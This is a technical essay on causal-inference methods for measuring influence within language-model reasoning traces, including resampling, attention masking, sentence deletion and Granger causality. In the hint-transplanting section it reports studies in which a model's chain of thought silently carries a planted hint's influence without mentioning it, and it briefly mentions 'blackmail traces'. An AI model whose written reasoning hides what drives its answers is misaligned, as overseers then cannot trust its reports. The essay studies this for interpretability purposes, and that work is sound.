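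Adjustment can also make an effect appear where there is none. Hernán and Robins describe an imaginary trial with 32,000 patients and two rounds of treatment, neither of which affects later health. The average health score is 54.7 for patients treated both times and 68 for patients never treated, so treatment looks harmful by 13.3 points. Adjusting for the CD4 count between the rounds only reduces the apparent harm to 8 points. The remaining error comes from hidden immune damage, which lowers both the count and later health. If a patient's count is low despite treatment, the damage is probably severe, so comparing treated and untreated patients with the same count compares sicker people with healthier ones. The correct calculation gives both groups an average of 60.

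### The g-formula

The correct calculation is an instance of the g-formula, which Martin, Santacatterina and Díaz (2024), in *Non-parametric efficient estimation of marginal structural models with multi-valued time-varying treatments*, credit to a 1986 paper by James Robins. For two steps it is

```
P( right | do(S1 = a, S2 = b) )
   =  sum over l of   P( L = l | S1 = a )  ·  P( right | S1 = a, L = l, S2 = b )
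```

With K chosen steps a₁ to a_K, and l_k standing for whatever happens just before step k, it becomes

```
E[ Y | do(a₁, ..., a_K) ]
   =  sum over l₁, ..., l_K of
        E[ Y | all a, all l ]  ·  product over k of  P( l_k | earlier a, earlier l )
```

The formula includes the probability of everything except the steps we set. Martin and colleagues write it as a recursion that starts at the end. In the example, we first find the chance of a right answer when both steps are present, which is 0.8 with L and 0.4 without it. We then average the two, weighting them by the probability of L given S1, which again gives 0.72.

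The same formula separates direct from indirect influence. If we hold S2 fixed and change only S1, the chance of a right answer changes by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.20, which is the direct effect of S1. If we let S2 respond, S1 also raises the probability of S2 from 0.34 to 0.74, which adds 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. The total effect of S1 is therefore 0.28, which is what resampling would measure. If we held both L and S2 fixed, the effect of S1 would be zero. Because the direct effect depends on which later steps are held fixed, researchers who report one have to specify those steps.

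The formula needs three assumptions. Sequential exchangeability means that there is no unrecorded confounder, so given the recorded history, whether a step occurs is independent of what the outcome would be with or without it. Positivity means that each step we want to set has a nonzero probability after every history that could arise. Consistency means that setting a step has the same effect as that step occurring on its own.

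In medicine, exchangeability is usually the hardest assumption to justify. Hernán and Robins say that nobody can be certain the recorded variables are sufficient for it. Their ideal study is a sequentially randomised experiment, in which each treatment is assigned at random with probabilities that depend only on the recorded history, but they note that such studies are rare. Every trace sampled from a language model is a sequentially randomised experiment, because each token is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the preceding text, and the researcher has all of that text.

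### No two prefixes repeat

If we condition on the full text before a step, no hidden variable can confound the step's effect. But we won't find another trace with the same preceding text. If two traces have an even chance of agreeing at each new token, they will agree on the first 20 tokens in about one in a million pairs, and a reasoning trace has thousands of tokens. Each observed history therefore occurs once, and we have no second continuation to compare with the first.

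Nakamura and Imai (2026) met this problem in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, where they study how sentences in a text affect human readers. They point out that exchangeability holds by design when the researcher has the whole text and assigns texts to readers at random. But positivity fails because earlier sentences may almost determine whether a later one contains the argument of interest.

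Part of their solution is to ask a milder question. Instead of forcing a step to be present or absent, they multiply its odds by a chosen factor δ:

```
new probability  =  δ·p / ( δ·p + 1 − p )
```

With δ = 2, a step that normally appears 10% of the time would appear 18% of the time, and one that never appears would still never appear, so answering the question doesn't require evidence about texts that never occur. The researchers also reproduce each text with a language model and train a small network to compress the model's activations into a few numbers that keep the confounding information. They compress the activations because the full set could be used to infer whether the argument was present, which would again leave nothing to compare. They applied the method to a survey experiment about US support for protesters in Hong Kong and found that an argument's effect depended on its position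 in the text. The outcome was the readers' opinions, so we can't judge from these results how well the method would work on a model's own chain of thought.

With a language model, researchers can also solve the problem directly by making the histories repeat, which isn't possible in medicine. In the example, they could write S1 into the trace, let the model continue to the point where S2 might come, insert either S2 or a step without it, and generate the rest. Averaging over many runs computes the g-formula by simulation. Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025) note in *DeepBlip* that in medicine this approach requires a model of how patients' conditions develop, which becomes much harder to build as the period gets longer. A language model generates the text itself, so researchers don't have to build a second model of it.

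Positivity, the condition that each step has some chance of occurring after every history, still matters. After a history without L, this model writes S2 only 10% of the time. A real model might almost never write a particular step after some histories, and a step inserted there would be off-policy.

### Labels bring confounding back

Another option, which takes less compute, is to reduce each sentence to a label such as "finds a mistake" or "redoes the calculation". Thousands of existing traces then share the same short history of labels, so we can compare them without generating new ones. But the labels omit most of the wording that the next step depended on.

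Suppose half of the sentences labelled "finds a mistake" identify the exact error and the other half are vague. After an exact sentence, the model redoes the calculation 90% of the time and reaches the right answer 80% of the time. After a vague one, these figures are 30% and 40%. Suppose also that redoing the calculation has no effect on whether the answer is right. Among traces with this label, those with a repeated calculation will be right 70% of the time and those without one 45%, because an exact diagnosis occurs in three quarters of the first group and one eighth of the second. Comparing the two groups would therefore give an apparent effect of 0.25 when the true effect is 0, and the g-formula would give the same error if it used this label.

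Part of the résumé study by Macar and colleagues depends on such labels. The name in each prompt suggested either a Black woman or a White man. They used a regression to predict the interview decision from the candidate's identity and from which of 16 sentence clusters appeared in the trace. The clusters accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of identity across eight résumés, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of them.

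The effect of identity itself is reliable, because the researchers set the name. The 77.5% figure is less reliable, because the regression treats the 16 clusters as if they did not affect one another, although a remark early in a trace affects which remarks come later. A cluster of sentences that only report the decision, such as "Therefore, the answer is no", would also seem to account for nearly all of the effect while causing almost none of it. The figure is therefore a better measure of how much of the bias is visible in the text than of how much the text causes.

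### Reweighting existing traces

Researchers can also correct the raw comparison with importance weights, which count some traces more heavily than others. In the example, 1,000 traces with S1 would include about 720 with both L and S2, and 20 with S2 but no L. We divide each count by the probability that the model would write S2 after that history:

```
with L        720 / 0.9  =  800
without L      20 / 0.1  =  200
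```

L now appears in 80% of the weighted traces, as it should after S1, and the weighted average is again 0.72.

More generally, suppose researchers have traces sampled from the model's usual distribution p and want to know the average outcome under an altered distribution q. They give each trace the weight

```
w  =  product over tokens t of   q( token t | text before )  /  p( token t | text before )
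```

Medical researchers have to estimate the probabilities used in such weights, and Martin and colleagues warn that a wrong model of these probabilities biases the result. A language model computes its token probabilities exactly, so the weights avoid this error, but they have to reflect the actual sampling settings. If the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, weighting cannot recover traces that contain them. The model also gives probabilities for tokens, not for labels such as "redoes the calculation". To find the probability of a label, researchers would have to generate several possible next sentences and count those that fit.

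The estimate becomes noisier on longer traces. The average of w is always 1, but the noise depends on its second moment, the average of w², which grows with each altered token. Suppose a token has two equally likely options, and q changes their probabilities to 61% and 39%. This multiplies the second moment by about 1.05. Over 200 such tokens the factor is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so roughly 17,000 reweighted traces would be as informative as one trace sampled directly from q. Nearly all of the total weight would belong to a few rare traces that a typical sample would miss. Ma and colleagues describe the same instability in medical data over long periods.

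Weights are therefore practical only for small changes. If q differs from p in one 20-token sentence and the model then continues as usual, every later ratio is 1 and the second moment is only about 2.7. For larger changes, generating new text is better.

### Masking attention to a sentence

Several methods use neither resampling nor weights. They keep the original trace and change which information is available to the model. Bogdan and colleagues used attention suppression, running R1-Distill-Qwen-14B over each of their 20 traces while blocking all later positions from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. At each later token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and those from a normal run, then averaged the logarithm of this divergence over each later sentence.

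The method keeps all later tokens the same, so it estimates a direct effect, one that doesn't pass through changes in the text. In the pens example, blocking attention to "3 × 4 = 12" might hardly change the prediction of "7", because the model can read the "12" again in "12 − 5 =". Sentences in between can't attend to the blocked sentence either, so their cached keys and values also lose whatever they had taken from it. The estimate therefore still includes indirect influence through the cache at intermediate positions, but excludes influence through the choice of tokens. Separating these two routes requires experiments that combine the text of one run with the cache of another.

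In the binary-digits trace, attention suppression revealed links between distant sentences. Sentence 12, the decision to recheck the answer of 20 digits, strongly affected sentence 43, the observation that the new result was 19. It also affected sentence 66, the explanation that leading zeros do not count. These links are encouraging because they fit the plain meaning of the text, but the researchers chose this case as an illustration.

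To check the method, Bogdan and colleagues compared its scores with the effects they had measured by resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34. They consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and measures total effects.

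We should expect some disagreement, because a planning sentence can have a large total effect and a small direct one. Once the model has followed the plan, it may no longer need to attend to it. A correlation of 0.20 is therefore compatible with an accurate measure of direct effects, but also with a poor one that responds to something else, such as how close together two sentences are. The higher correlation for nearby sentences makes distance less likely to be the whole explanation. A better test would compare attention suppression with another measure of direct effects.

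The same study also examined the model's attention without any intervention. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that plan, express doubt or check a result. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects on later sentences in the resampling data (correlation 0.22). Attention weights alone don't establish a cause, and the researchers note that a sentence's position in the trace confounds this measure. Disabling the receiver heads gave stronger evidence that they matter, because it reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads did.

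### Deleting a sentence and scoring the rest

AttriCoT, the method that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2026, removes the text itself. It splits the prompt and the output into units, usually sentences, and assumes that the log-probability of each output unit is a sum of contributions from the units before it:

```
average log-probability of unit t
   =  sum over prompt units s of          α(s,t) · [ s is present ]
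    + sum over earlier output units r of  β(r,t) · [ r is present ]
    + constant + noise
```

By default the method deletes one unit at a time, so scoring every pair takes S + T forward passes for S prompt units and T output units. With one deletion per run and no penalty for large scores in the fit, the equations have an exact solution, in which β(r,t) is the fall in the log-probability of unit t after deleting unit r. The linearity assumption matters only when a run deletes more than one unit.

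The scores measure direct effects on one particular sentence, with everything between the two units kept as originally written. AttriCoT uses only the tokens the model wrote, whereas attention suppression compares the whole distribution over next tokens.

Wei and colleagues tested the scores on four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. For each output unit, they removed the earlier units with the highest scores, up to a fifth of the total, and measured how far the output unit's log-probability fell. They summarised this as the area under a curve, where a larger area means the ranking found more influential units. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The masking column shows the better of two versions of attention suppression, and the last column shows the best result from asking a language model to rank the units.

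| Model | AttriCoT | Masking attention | Asking a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT was 3% to 19% better than masking on these problems, and it had the higher score in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and data set. The exception was Qwen3-8B on a set of logic puzzles, where masking scored 292.4 and AttriCoT scored 291.7, a difference within the margins of error. Adding deletions of random pairs doubled the number of forward passes and improved the results on GSM8K by less than 1%.

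The test favours AttriCoT because it deletes units and measures the fall in log-probability, which is also how AttriCoT computes its scores. Success means the effects of single deletions predict the effects of deleting several units together. It doesn't show whether the model relied on those units when it wrote the text. Like resampling, deleting one unit at a time also misses repetition. If two sentences both state that the product is 12, both get low scores.

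The scores suggest that the question's influence, relative to that of earlier reasoning, was high at the start of the output, fell, and then rose again between roughly the middle and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues propose that the models were returning to the question to check an answer, but they have not yet tested this.

### Transplanting reasoning written under a hint

Masking and deletion measure how one step affects another within a trace, while hint transplanting measures how much of a hint's influence on the answer passes through the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They sampled 100 replies in each condition and kept 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage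 points. For each question, they picked one trace that ended with the suggested answer but never mentioned the hint.

They then cut each trace after every sentence, appended the text before the cut to the same question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations. The hint is absent from these runs, so it can affect them only through the transplanted text. The method therefore estimates an indirect effect of the hint through the first i sentences, while everything after them can change in response.

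In most cases, the model without the hint gave the suggested answer gradually more often as the transplanted part got longer, and no single sentence was decisive. It didn't immediately reject the reasoning it had been given. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests that the hint made it less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, and that the model isn't simply inventing a justification for an answer it has already chosen.

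They selected only traces that ended with the suggested answer, which complicates this conclusion. As with the blackmail traces, some of the rise would appear even without a hint. A fair control would take traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint and cut them in the same way. The difference between the two curves would be the effect of the hint. Alternatively, researchers could transplant all of the hinted traces, whatever their answers.

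With complete chains of thought, the influence of a hint divides neatly into parts. Write Y(h, c) for the rate of the suggested answer when the prompt has hint status h and the reasoning comes from a run with hint status c. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Reasoning from a run without the hint | Reasoning from a run with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 30% |
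| Prompt with the hint | 15% | 40% |

The total effect of the hint is 40 − 10 = 30 points. The natural indirect effect, through the reasoning alone, is 30 − 10 = 20 points. The natural direct effect, with the reasoning left as it would have been without the hint, is 15 − 10 = 5 points. The other 5 points appear only when the hint and the hinted reasoning occur together. In medicine, estimating these effects requires assumptions, because no patient can take a drug and keep the blood count they would have had without it. With a language model, researchers can test all four combinations of hint and reasoning by copying text.

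Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used this kind of mediation analysis in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and found that reasoning that never mentioned a hint could still carry part of the hint's influence on the answer. Their main experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than current leading models. The finding agrees with the transplanting results, so a chain of thought can omit a cause of the answer and still be one of the steps through which that cause acts.

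### Unnatural inputs

Masking and deletion share a weakness with the handwritten insertions discussed earlier. A model isn't trained on text in which one sentence is masked at every layer, or in which "Wait, that can't be right" follows no claim that could be wrong. Its predictions may therefore change because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because they depended on the missing information. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that attention suppression makes the model process information in a way unlike anything in its training. In the g-formula's terms, consistency fails because "the sentence is absent" can mean that researchers masked it, deleted it or replaced it, and each version may have a different effect.

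The problem is hard to avoid when measuring direct effects. To measure one, we change an early step and keep the later text. The more the later text depends on the early step, the less likely the model is to write the changed step and the later text together, so the test becomes less natural. In the pens example, "3 × 4 = 13" followed by "12 − 5 = 7" is a strange text because the subtraction depends on the multiplication.

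A conclusion based on one kind of edit may not hold for another. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that did not mention a hint and tested them in two other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they retrained the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checked whether it then gave a different answer without any written reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B appeared to depend on its reasoning more often in the unlearning test, while Gemma-3-4B did so more often in the test with dots. The tests measure somewhat different things, so both results could be right.

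Smaller edits make the altered text less strange. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) keeps each step but adds small random amounts to its numbers, then appends "The final result is" to get an immediate answer. It runs this test with the earlier steps intact and again with their numbers altered too. When the earlier steps are intact, the model may be able to work out the right number from them, so a step that matters can look unimportant. Altering the earlier steps prevents this and shows whether the step is enough to produce the answer by itself. No later steps come before the answer, so the test estimates the step's direct effect on what the model would answer at that point. The method only works on steps that contain numbers, and a wrong number also adds new information that may mislead the model.

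Researchers can also estimate how much of a measured effect comes only from the strangeness of the altered input. They could mask or delete sentences of similar length that carry no relevant information, such as a repeated statement of the task, and use the average change as a baseline. If removing a calculation has hardly more effect than removing such a sentence, the score is little evidence about the calculation. Researchers could also try several on-policy replacements and check whether the results are similar.

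Transplanted reasoning is less open to this objection, because a model wrote the text as a continuous passage and the continuation can respond to it. The text could still be unusual for the model without the hint. Researchers can check this simply with importance weights, using two forward passes to compute the text's probability with and without the hint. If the two probabilities are close, the model could easily have written the same reasoning without the hint. If the text is thousands of times less likely without the hint, the continuations show how the model responds to reasoning it would hardly ever produce by itself.

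## Granger causality and transfer entropy on recorded activations

Resampling, masking and deletion require researchers to change something and run the model again. Economists and neuroscientists often can't run such experiments on the systems they study, so they use measures of influence that need only recordings. The two best known, Granger causality and transfer entropy, measure how much the past of one series improves predictions of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. In a language model, the two series could be the activations of two features at each token of an answer. Recording them adds little computation to generating the text, and one run can supply the activations of thousands of features.

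### Predicting with and without a second series

Write A(t) and B(t) for the activations of two features at token t. The test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in the 1960s compares two regressions, one that predicts B from its own past and one that also uses the past of A:

```
restricted:  B(t) = c  + a₁·B(t−1) + ... + a_p·B(t−p) + e(t)

full:        B(t) = c' + a'₁·B(t−1) + ... + a'_p·B(t−p)
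                       + b₁·A(t−1) + ... + b_p·A(t−p) + e'(t)

F(A→B) = ln( variance of e / variance of e' )
```

The number of past tokens, p, is called the number of lags. If A's past does not improve the prediction of B, the two errors have the same variance and F is zero. Otherwise F is positive, and A is said to "Granger-cause" B.

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, replaces the variance of the error with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

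```
T(A→B) = H( B(t) | past of B )  −  H( B(t) | past of B, past of A )
```

The formula doesn't assume a straight-line relation between the two series. When all the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution, though, the two measures contain the same information, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. The constants cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

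```
T(A→B) = ½ · ln( variance of e / variance of e' ) = ½ · F(A→B)
```

If including A reduces the error variance from 1.00 to 0.90, F is 0.105 and T is half of that, which is 0.053 nats or 0.076 bits.

Feature activations are far from Gaussian, since each feature is inactive at most tokens. Transfer entropy can therefore detect relations between features that a linear regression misses, but it is harder to estimate.

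### Applying the measures to two features

Researchers could adapt neuroscientists' standard procedure for such tests to features. They would first record both features at every token of one or more traces. A feature at layer 10 can influence one at layer 20 at the same token, and an analysis that uses only earlier tokens would miss this. A layer-20 feature can affect a layer-10 feature only at later tokens and only through the sampled text, because influence through the cache moves up through the layers.

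Next, the researchers would choose the number of lags, for example by testing which number predicts best on traces they had set aside. Any practical number may miss longer-range influences, because attention can reach back thousands of tokens and a regression with that many lags would need enormous amounts of data. They would also choose the baseline model, which always contains B's own past and can include other things that might explain B, such as other features or the position in the text.

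In the Granger causality test, if there is no true relation, n × F over n tokens approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. With five lags (p = 5), n × F exceeds 11.1 only 5% of the time by chance. An F of 0.105 gives 10.5 after 100 tokens, just short of that threshold, and 53 after 500 tokens.

Transfer entropy generally has no simple reference distribution. Researchers can create one from the data by repeatedly pairing feature A from one trace with feature B from another trace on the same prompt. This keeps the typical pattern of each series but breaks any link specific to one trace. Small samples are a serious problem. If both features are reduced to "active" or "inactive", with five lags of each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, so a trace of 1,000 tokens gives an average of about one observation per history. Barnett and colleagues warn that estimates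 based on simple binning often fail to converge to the correct value.

Finally, the researchers have to correct for the number of tests. Fifty features form 2,450 ordered pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 122 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for n × F from 11.1 to about 29. The researchers would then need about 280 tokens for an F of 0.105 to pass.

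When estimated along a single trace, both measures also assume that the relation between the series stays the same over time. This assumption often fails for a chain of thought that sets up a problem, calculates, and then checks the result. Two features that are both more active during checking could predict each other only because each indicates which stage the text has reached.

### A planted common cause

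Suppose an unrecorded plan signal P is a fair coin flip at every token. Feature A copies P one token later, and feature B copies it two tokens later. Neither feature affects the other.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B's past doesn't help predict its next value, so the uncertainty about that value is 1 bit. A's last value always equals B's next one, so including A reduces the uncertainty to zero. Transfer entropy from A to B is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a binary feature, while from B to A it is zero. Switching A off would leave B unchanged, even though the result looks like clear evidence that A influences B.

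If we include the last two values of the plan in the baseline, they predict B perfectly, and the transfer entropy from A to B falls to zero. The last value alone would not be enough, because B copies the plan from two tokens back.

Granger's original definition avoided this problem by requiring the baseline to include all the information in the universe, as *Qualitative Approximations to Causality* points out. In practice, researchers include only what they have recorded. *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (2026), which uses Granger tests to trace faults, states that the causal reading then holds only if the series have no hidden common causes.

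Collecting more data doesn't correct this error. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) simulated a chain of five variables, each driving the next, and hid the middle one. A Granger analysis with five lags and a Bonferroni correction found three direct links that did not exist. For the link from the second variable to the fourth, the test statistic rose from 19.1 with 2,000 time steps to 799.8 with 50,000. The second variable does influence the fourth through the hidden one, so the analysis was wrong only in treating the influence as direct, whereas in the planted example there is no influence at all.

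Recording the plan as well does not show whether A or the plan influences B. Once A is in the baseline, the plan adds nothing to predictions of B either, so the transfer entropy from the plan to B is also zero. Together, the two results would suggest that neither influences B. If B copied A instead of the plan, all three series would be the same, but switching A off would now change B. This is a simple case of the theorem that observations alone are not, in general, enough to answer questions about interventions, described in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023).

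Real measurements of a plan would also contain errors. If a probe reads the plan correctly 90% of the time and its errors are random, using the probe's output in place of the plan leaves a transfer entropy of 0.47 bits from A to B. Transfer entropy can also miss a real influence. If the plan never changes during an answer, B stays constant too, so B's own past predicts it perfectly and the transfer entropy from the plan to B is zero, even though the plan determines B.

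### When the text determines the activations

With a language model, researchers can include every common cause in the baseline, because they have the whole text. But the tokens so far determine every activation, so this removes the effect they were looking for. Once we know the text, learning the value of feature A tells us nothing new:

```
T( A → next token | whole text )
   =  H( next token | text )  −  H( next token | text, A )
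   =  0
```

The result is zero for every feature, including one that made the model choose the token. It is also zero for the influence of A on feature B at the next position, because given the text, the only uncertainty about B comes from the random draw of the next token, and A contains no information about that draw.

This is a more severe form of the positivity problem, in which histories almost never repeat. Here even a million repeats of the same text would not help, because A would have the same value each time, leaving nothing to compare.

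Transfer entropy is always zero if the baseline contains the whole text. If the baseline contains less, transfer entropy can be positive, but the text can then confound the result because it is a common cause of both series. Suppose A is active inside an open bracket and B is active on closing brackets. A's past will help predict B because open brackets usually get closed, even if no later layer uses A and the model keeps track of brackets by other means.

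Transfer entropy has a related problem in systems without randomness. Bian and Bollt (2025) prove in *The problem of infinite information flow* that when the next value of a continuous variable V is an exact function of its current value and a second continuous variable U, the transfer entropy from U to V is typically either zero or infinite. One of their examples adds two numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the fractional part. Another multiplies the sum by 100 first, so knowing the inputs to only two decimal places no longer helps predict the result. Transfer entropy is infinite in both cases, so it can't show that less usable information gets through in the second.

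Estimates from real data are always finite, but their size depends on how coarsely the analyst measures. Bian and Bollt propose dividing the range into equal bins and comparing systems at the same bin size. For a function that multiplies a uniformly distributed number by d and keeps the fractional part, 300 bins give ln(300/d), which is 5.0 for d = 2 and 3.4 for d = 10. Finer bins raise both figures by the same amount, so only the difference between them is meaningful.

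A language model's activations can't produce a true infinity, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of a given length, but they have a similar problem. The exact value of an active feature may well differ for almost every text, so it could identify the text. An analysis that used exact values could then predict B from A as well as from the text itself, whatever concept A stood for. Rounding the values prevents this, but the result then depends on how they are rounded.

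Researchers can restore the missing variation by setting feature A at random. Suppose they fix the text, switch A on or off by a coin flip, and find that the next token is "yes" 80% of the time when A is on and 20% when it is off. A and the next token then share 0.28 bits of information. Because the coin flip has no common cause with the token, this shared information reflects a real effect of A.

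### Influence that two sources have only together

Even without a hidden cause, transfer entropy can misrepresent how several sources combine. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) show this in *Information Flows?* using exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

In their first example, X is a fresh coin flip at each step, and Y(t) = X(t−1) ⊕ Y(t−1). Y's past alone does not help to predict Y, but adding X's past makes the prediction certain, so transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. X's past alone does not help either, and adding Y's past to it would also remove 1 bit of uncertainty. The information comes from the two pasts together, but transfer entropy assigns all of it to X, so it would be misleading to say that one bit flows from X to Y at each step.

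The second example shows the opposite problem, where transfer entropy misses a real influence. X and Y are independent coin flips, and Z(t) = X(t−1) ⊕ Y(t−1). Transfer entropy to Z is zero from both X and Y, although flipping either one always flips Z. Including the other input in the baseline reveals the influence but overstates it, because transfer entropy is then 1 bit from each input, while Z contains only 1 bit in total.

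To explain these results, James and colleagues split the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source, unique information (U₁ or U₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (S) only from both together.

```
information from source 1 alone             =  R + U₁
information from source 1, given source 2   =  U₁ + S
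```

Adding source 2 to the baseline removes the redundant information R but brings in the synergistic information S. In the planted example, everything A contained about B was redundant with the plan, so none of it remained. In the exclusive-or examples, all the information is synergistic. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, and object only to calling this a flow of information.

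Language contains similar combinations. Whether a phrase is favourable depends on both its adjective and whether it is negated, since "not bad" is praise and "not good" is criticism. Suppose good and bad adjectives are equally common, and 10% of phrases contain a negation. A feature for the adjective would then provide 0.53 bits about a later feature for the overall judgement, while a feature for negation would provide none. A pairwise analysis would therefore miss the negation, although adding or removing it always reverses the judgement.

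### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued over what Granger causality can show about brain recordings. Stokes (2015) argued against it in a doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, and published a version with Patrick Purdon in 2017. One of the thesis's two main criticisms is that fitting the restricted and full regressions separately can give estimates with large errors and, when analysts break the result down by frequency, even impossible negative values.

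Barnett, Barrett and Seth replied in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* (2017) that existing software had already fixed this problem by fitting only the full model and deriving the restricted one from it. When they applied this method to 10,000 simulated series from one of Stokes and Purdon's examples, the exaggerated errors disappeared. *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2017) also reported that the problems shrank or disappeared when the simulations were repeated with updated methods. Stokes and Purdon conceded the point in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al.* (2017), but noted that many analysts still fitted the two models separately.

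The other criticism was that the measure ignores how the receiving system responds. A simple case shows why. Let A be random noise with variance 1, let e be independent noise with the same variance, and let

```
B(t) = r · B(t−1) + A(t−1) + e(t)
```

The prediction error has variance 2 without A and 1 with A, so F is ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the value of r. But r determines how long an effect lasts. If r is 0, raising A by one unit raises B by one unit for a single step. If r is 0.9, the effect fades slowly and adds up to ten units. Granger causality could therefore give the same score to a feature whose influence lasts for one token and a feature whose influence persists for a paragraph. Resampling would distinguish them if the longer influence had a larger effect on the outcome.

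Barnett and colleagues agree that the measure has this property but don't regard it as a defect, because they think Granger causality measures directed information flow and was never meant to describe the mechanism. Stokes and Purdon reply that people who analyse data to understand a mechanism will read the result as a description of it, whatever the official definition. Both sides therefore accept that a Granger score doesn't describe the mechanism, which is what interpretability researchers usually want to understand.

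In *Misunderstandings regarding the application of Granger causality in neuroscience* (2017), Barnett and colleagues listed what they considered the real problems: relations that change over time, nonlinearity, outside influences, noise, and the way recordings sample and average the activity. Researchers can record a language model's activations without measurement noise or gaps, so the last two problems are much less serious there, but the first three remain.

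### A test on a microprocessor

Such methods are hard to judge on the brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Its "behaviours" were three video games it ran: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

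For its Granger analysis, "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" averaged the switching activity of the transistors in each of five regions of the processor, to imitate recordings of electrical activity in brain regions. Two regions were parts of the decoder, which interprets instructions. The other three contained the status bits, the registers (which store numbers) and the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic). The analysis correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator. However, it wrongly found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, when the processor ran Donkey Kong. It also missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the processor ran Pitfall.

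Averaging over regions makes the task harder, and an analysis of individual transistors might have done better. But like a language model and unlike a brain, the chip is deterministic given its inputs, and researchers can record all of it. The analysis still produced basic mistakes about which part influences which.

Interventions on the chip were also easy to misread. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. These transistors performed simple operations, such as addition, that only some games needed, but a naive observer might have concluded that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong. An intervention can show that a part matters in a given test without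 showing what the part does.

Backup mechanisms are another difficulty for Granger analysis. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a study of a neural circuit in which the features that kept the circuit working after damage also made the analysis fail.

### Uses with language models

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to estimate transfer entropy between people in a conversation. The model scores a speaker's next message twice, once normally and once with attention from that message to the other speaker's earlier messages blocked. The average difference in log-probability is the estimate:

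```
T(source → target) = average of
     log p( target's message | all earlier messages )
   − log p( target's message | all earlier messages except the source's )
```

They tested it on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The estimate was 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the opposite direction. In 133 counselling sessions, the estimate from therapist to client was 1.62 in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones, which fits the idea that good counsellors follow the client's lead. But only 23 of the sessions were low-quality. The measure also fell when persuaders told personal stories. Goodall and colleagues point out that this means only that the next reply was less predictable from what the persuader had said, not that the stories were unpersuasive.

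This study of the speakers is purely observational, because nobody changed what anyone said. But blocking attention intervenes on the language model, much like the attention suppression that Bogdan and colleagues applied to chains of thought. Using the measure on a model's own reasoning would avoid the determinism problem, because the blocked run produces activations that the text alone would not. The result would again be a direct effect measured on an unnatural input. It would only approximate transfer entropy, because other messages can still attend to the source and pass on some of its content.

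Other work records activations first and then intervenes on the model. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had several open-weight models write 100-token responses and recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the heads' current values provide about their next values, and separated the synergistic part from the redundant part. Synergy was highest in the middle layers. This pattern was absent from an untrained model and emerged during training.

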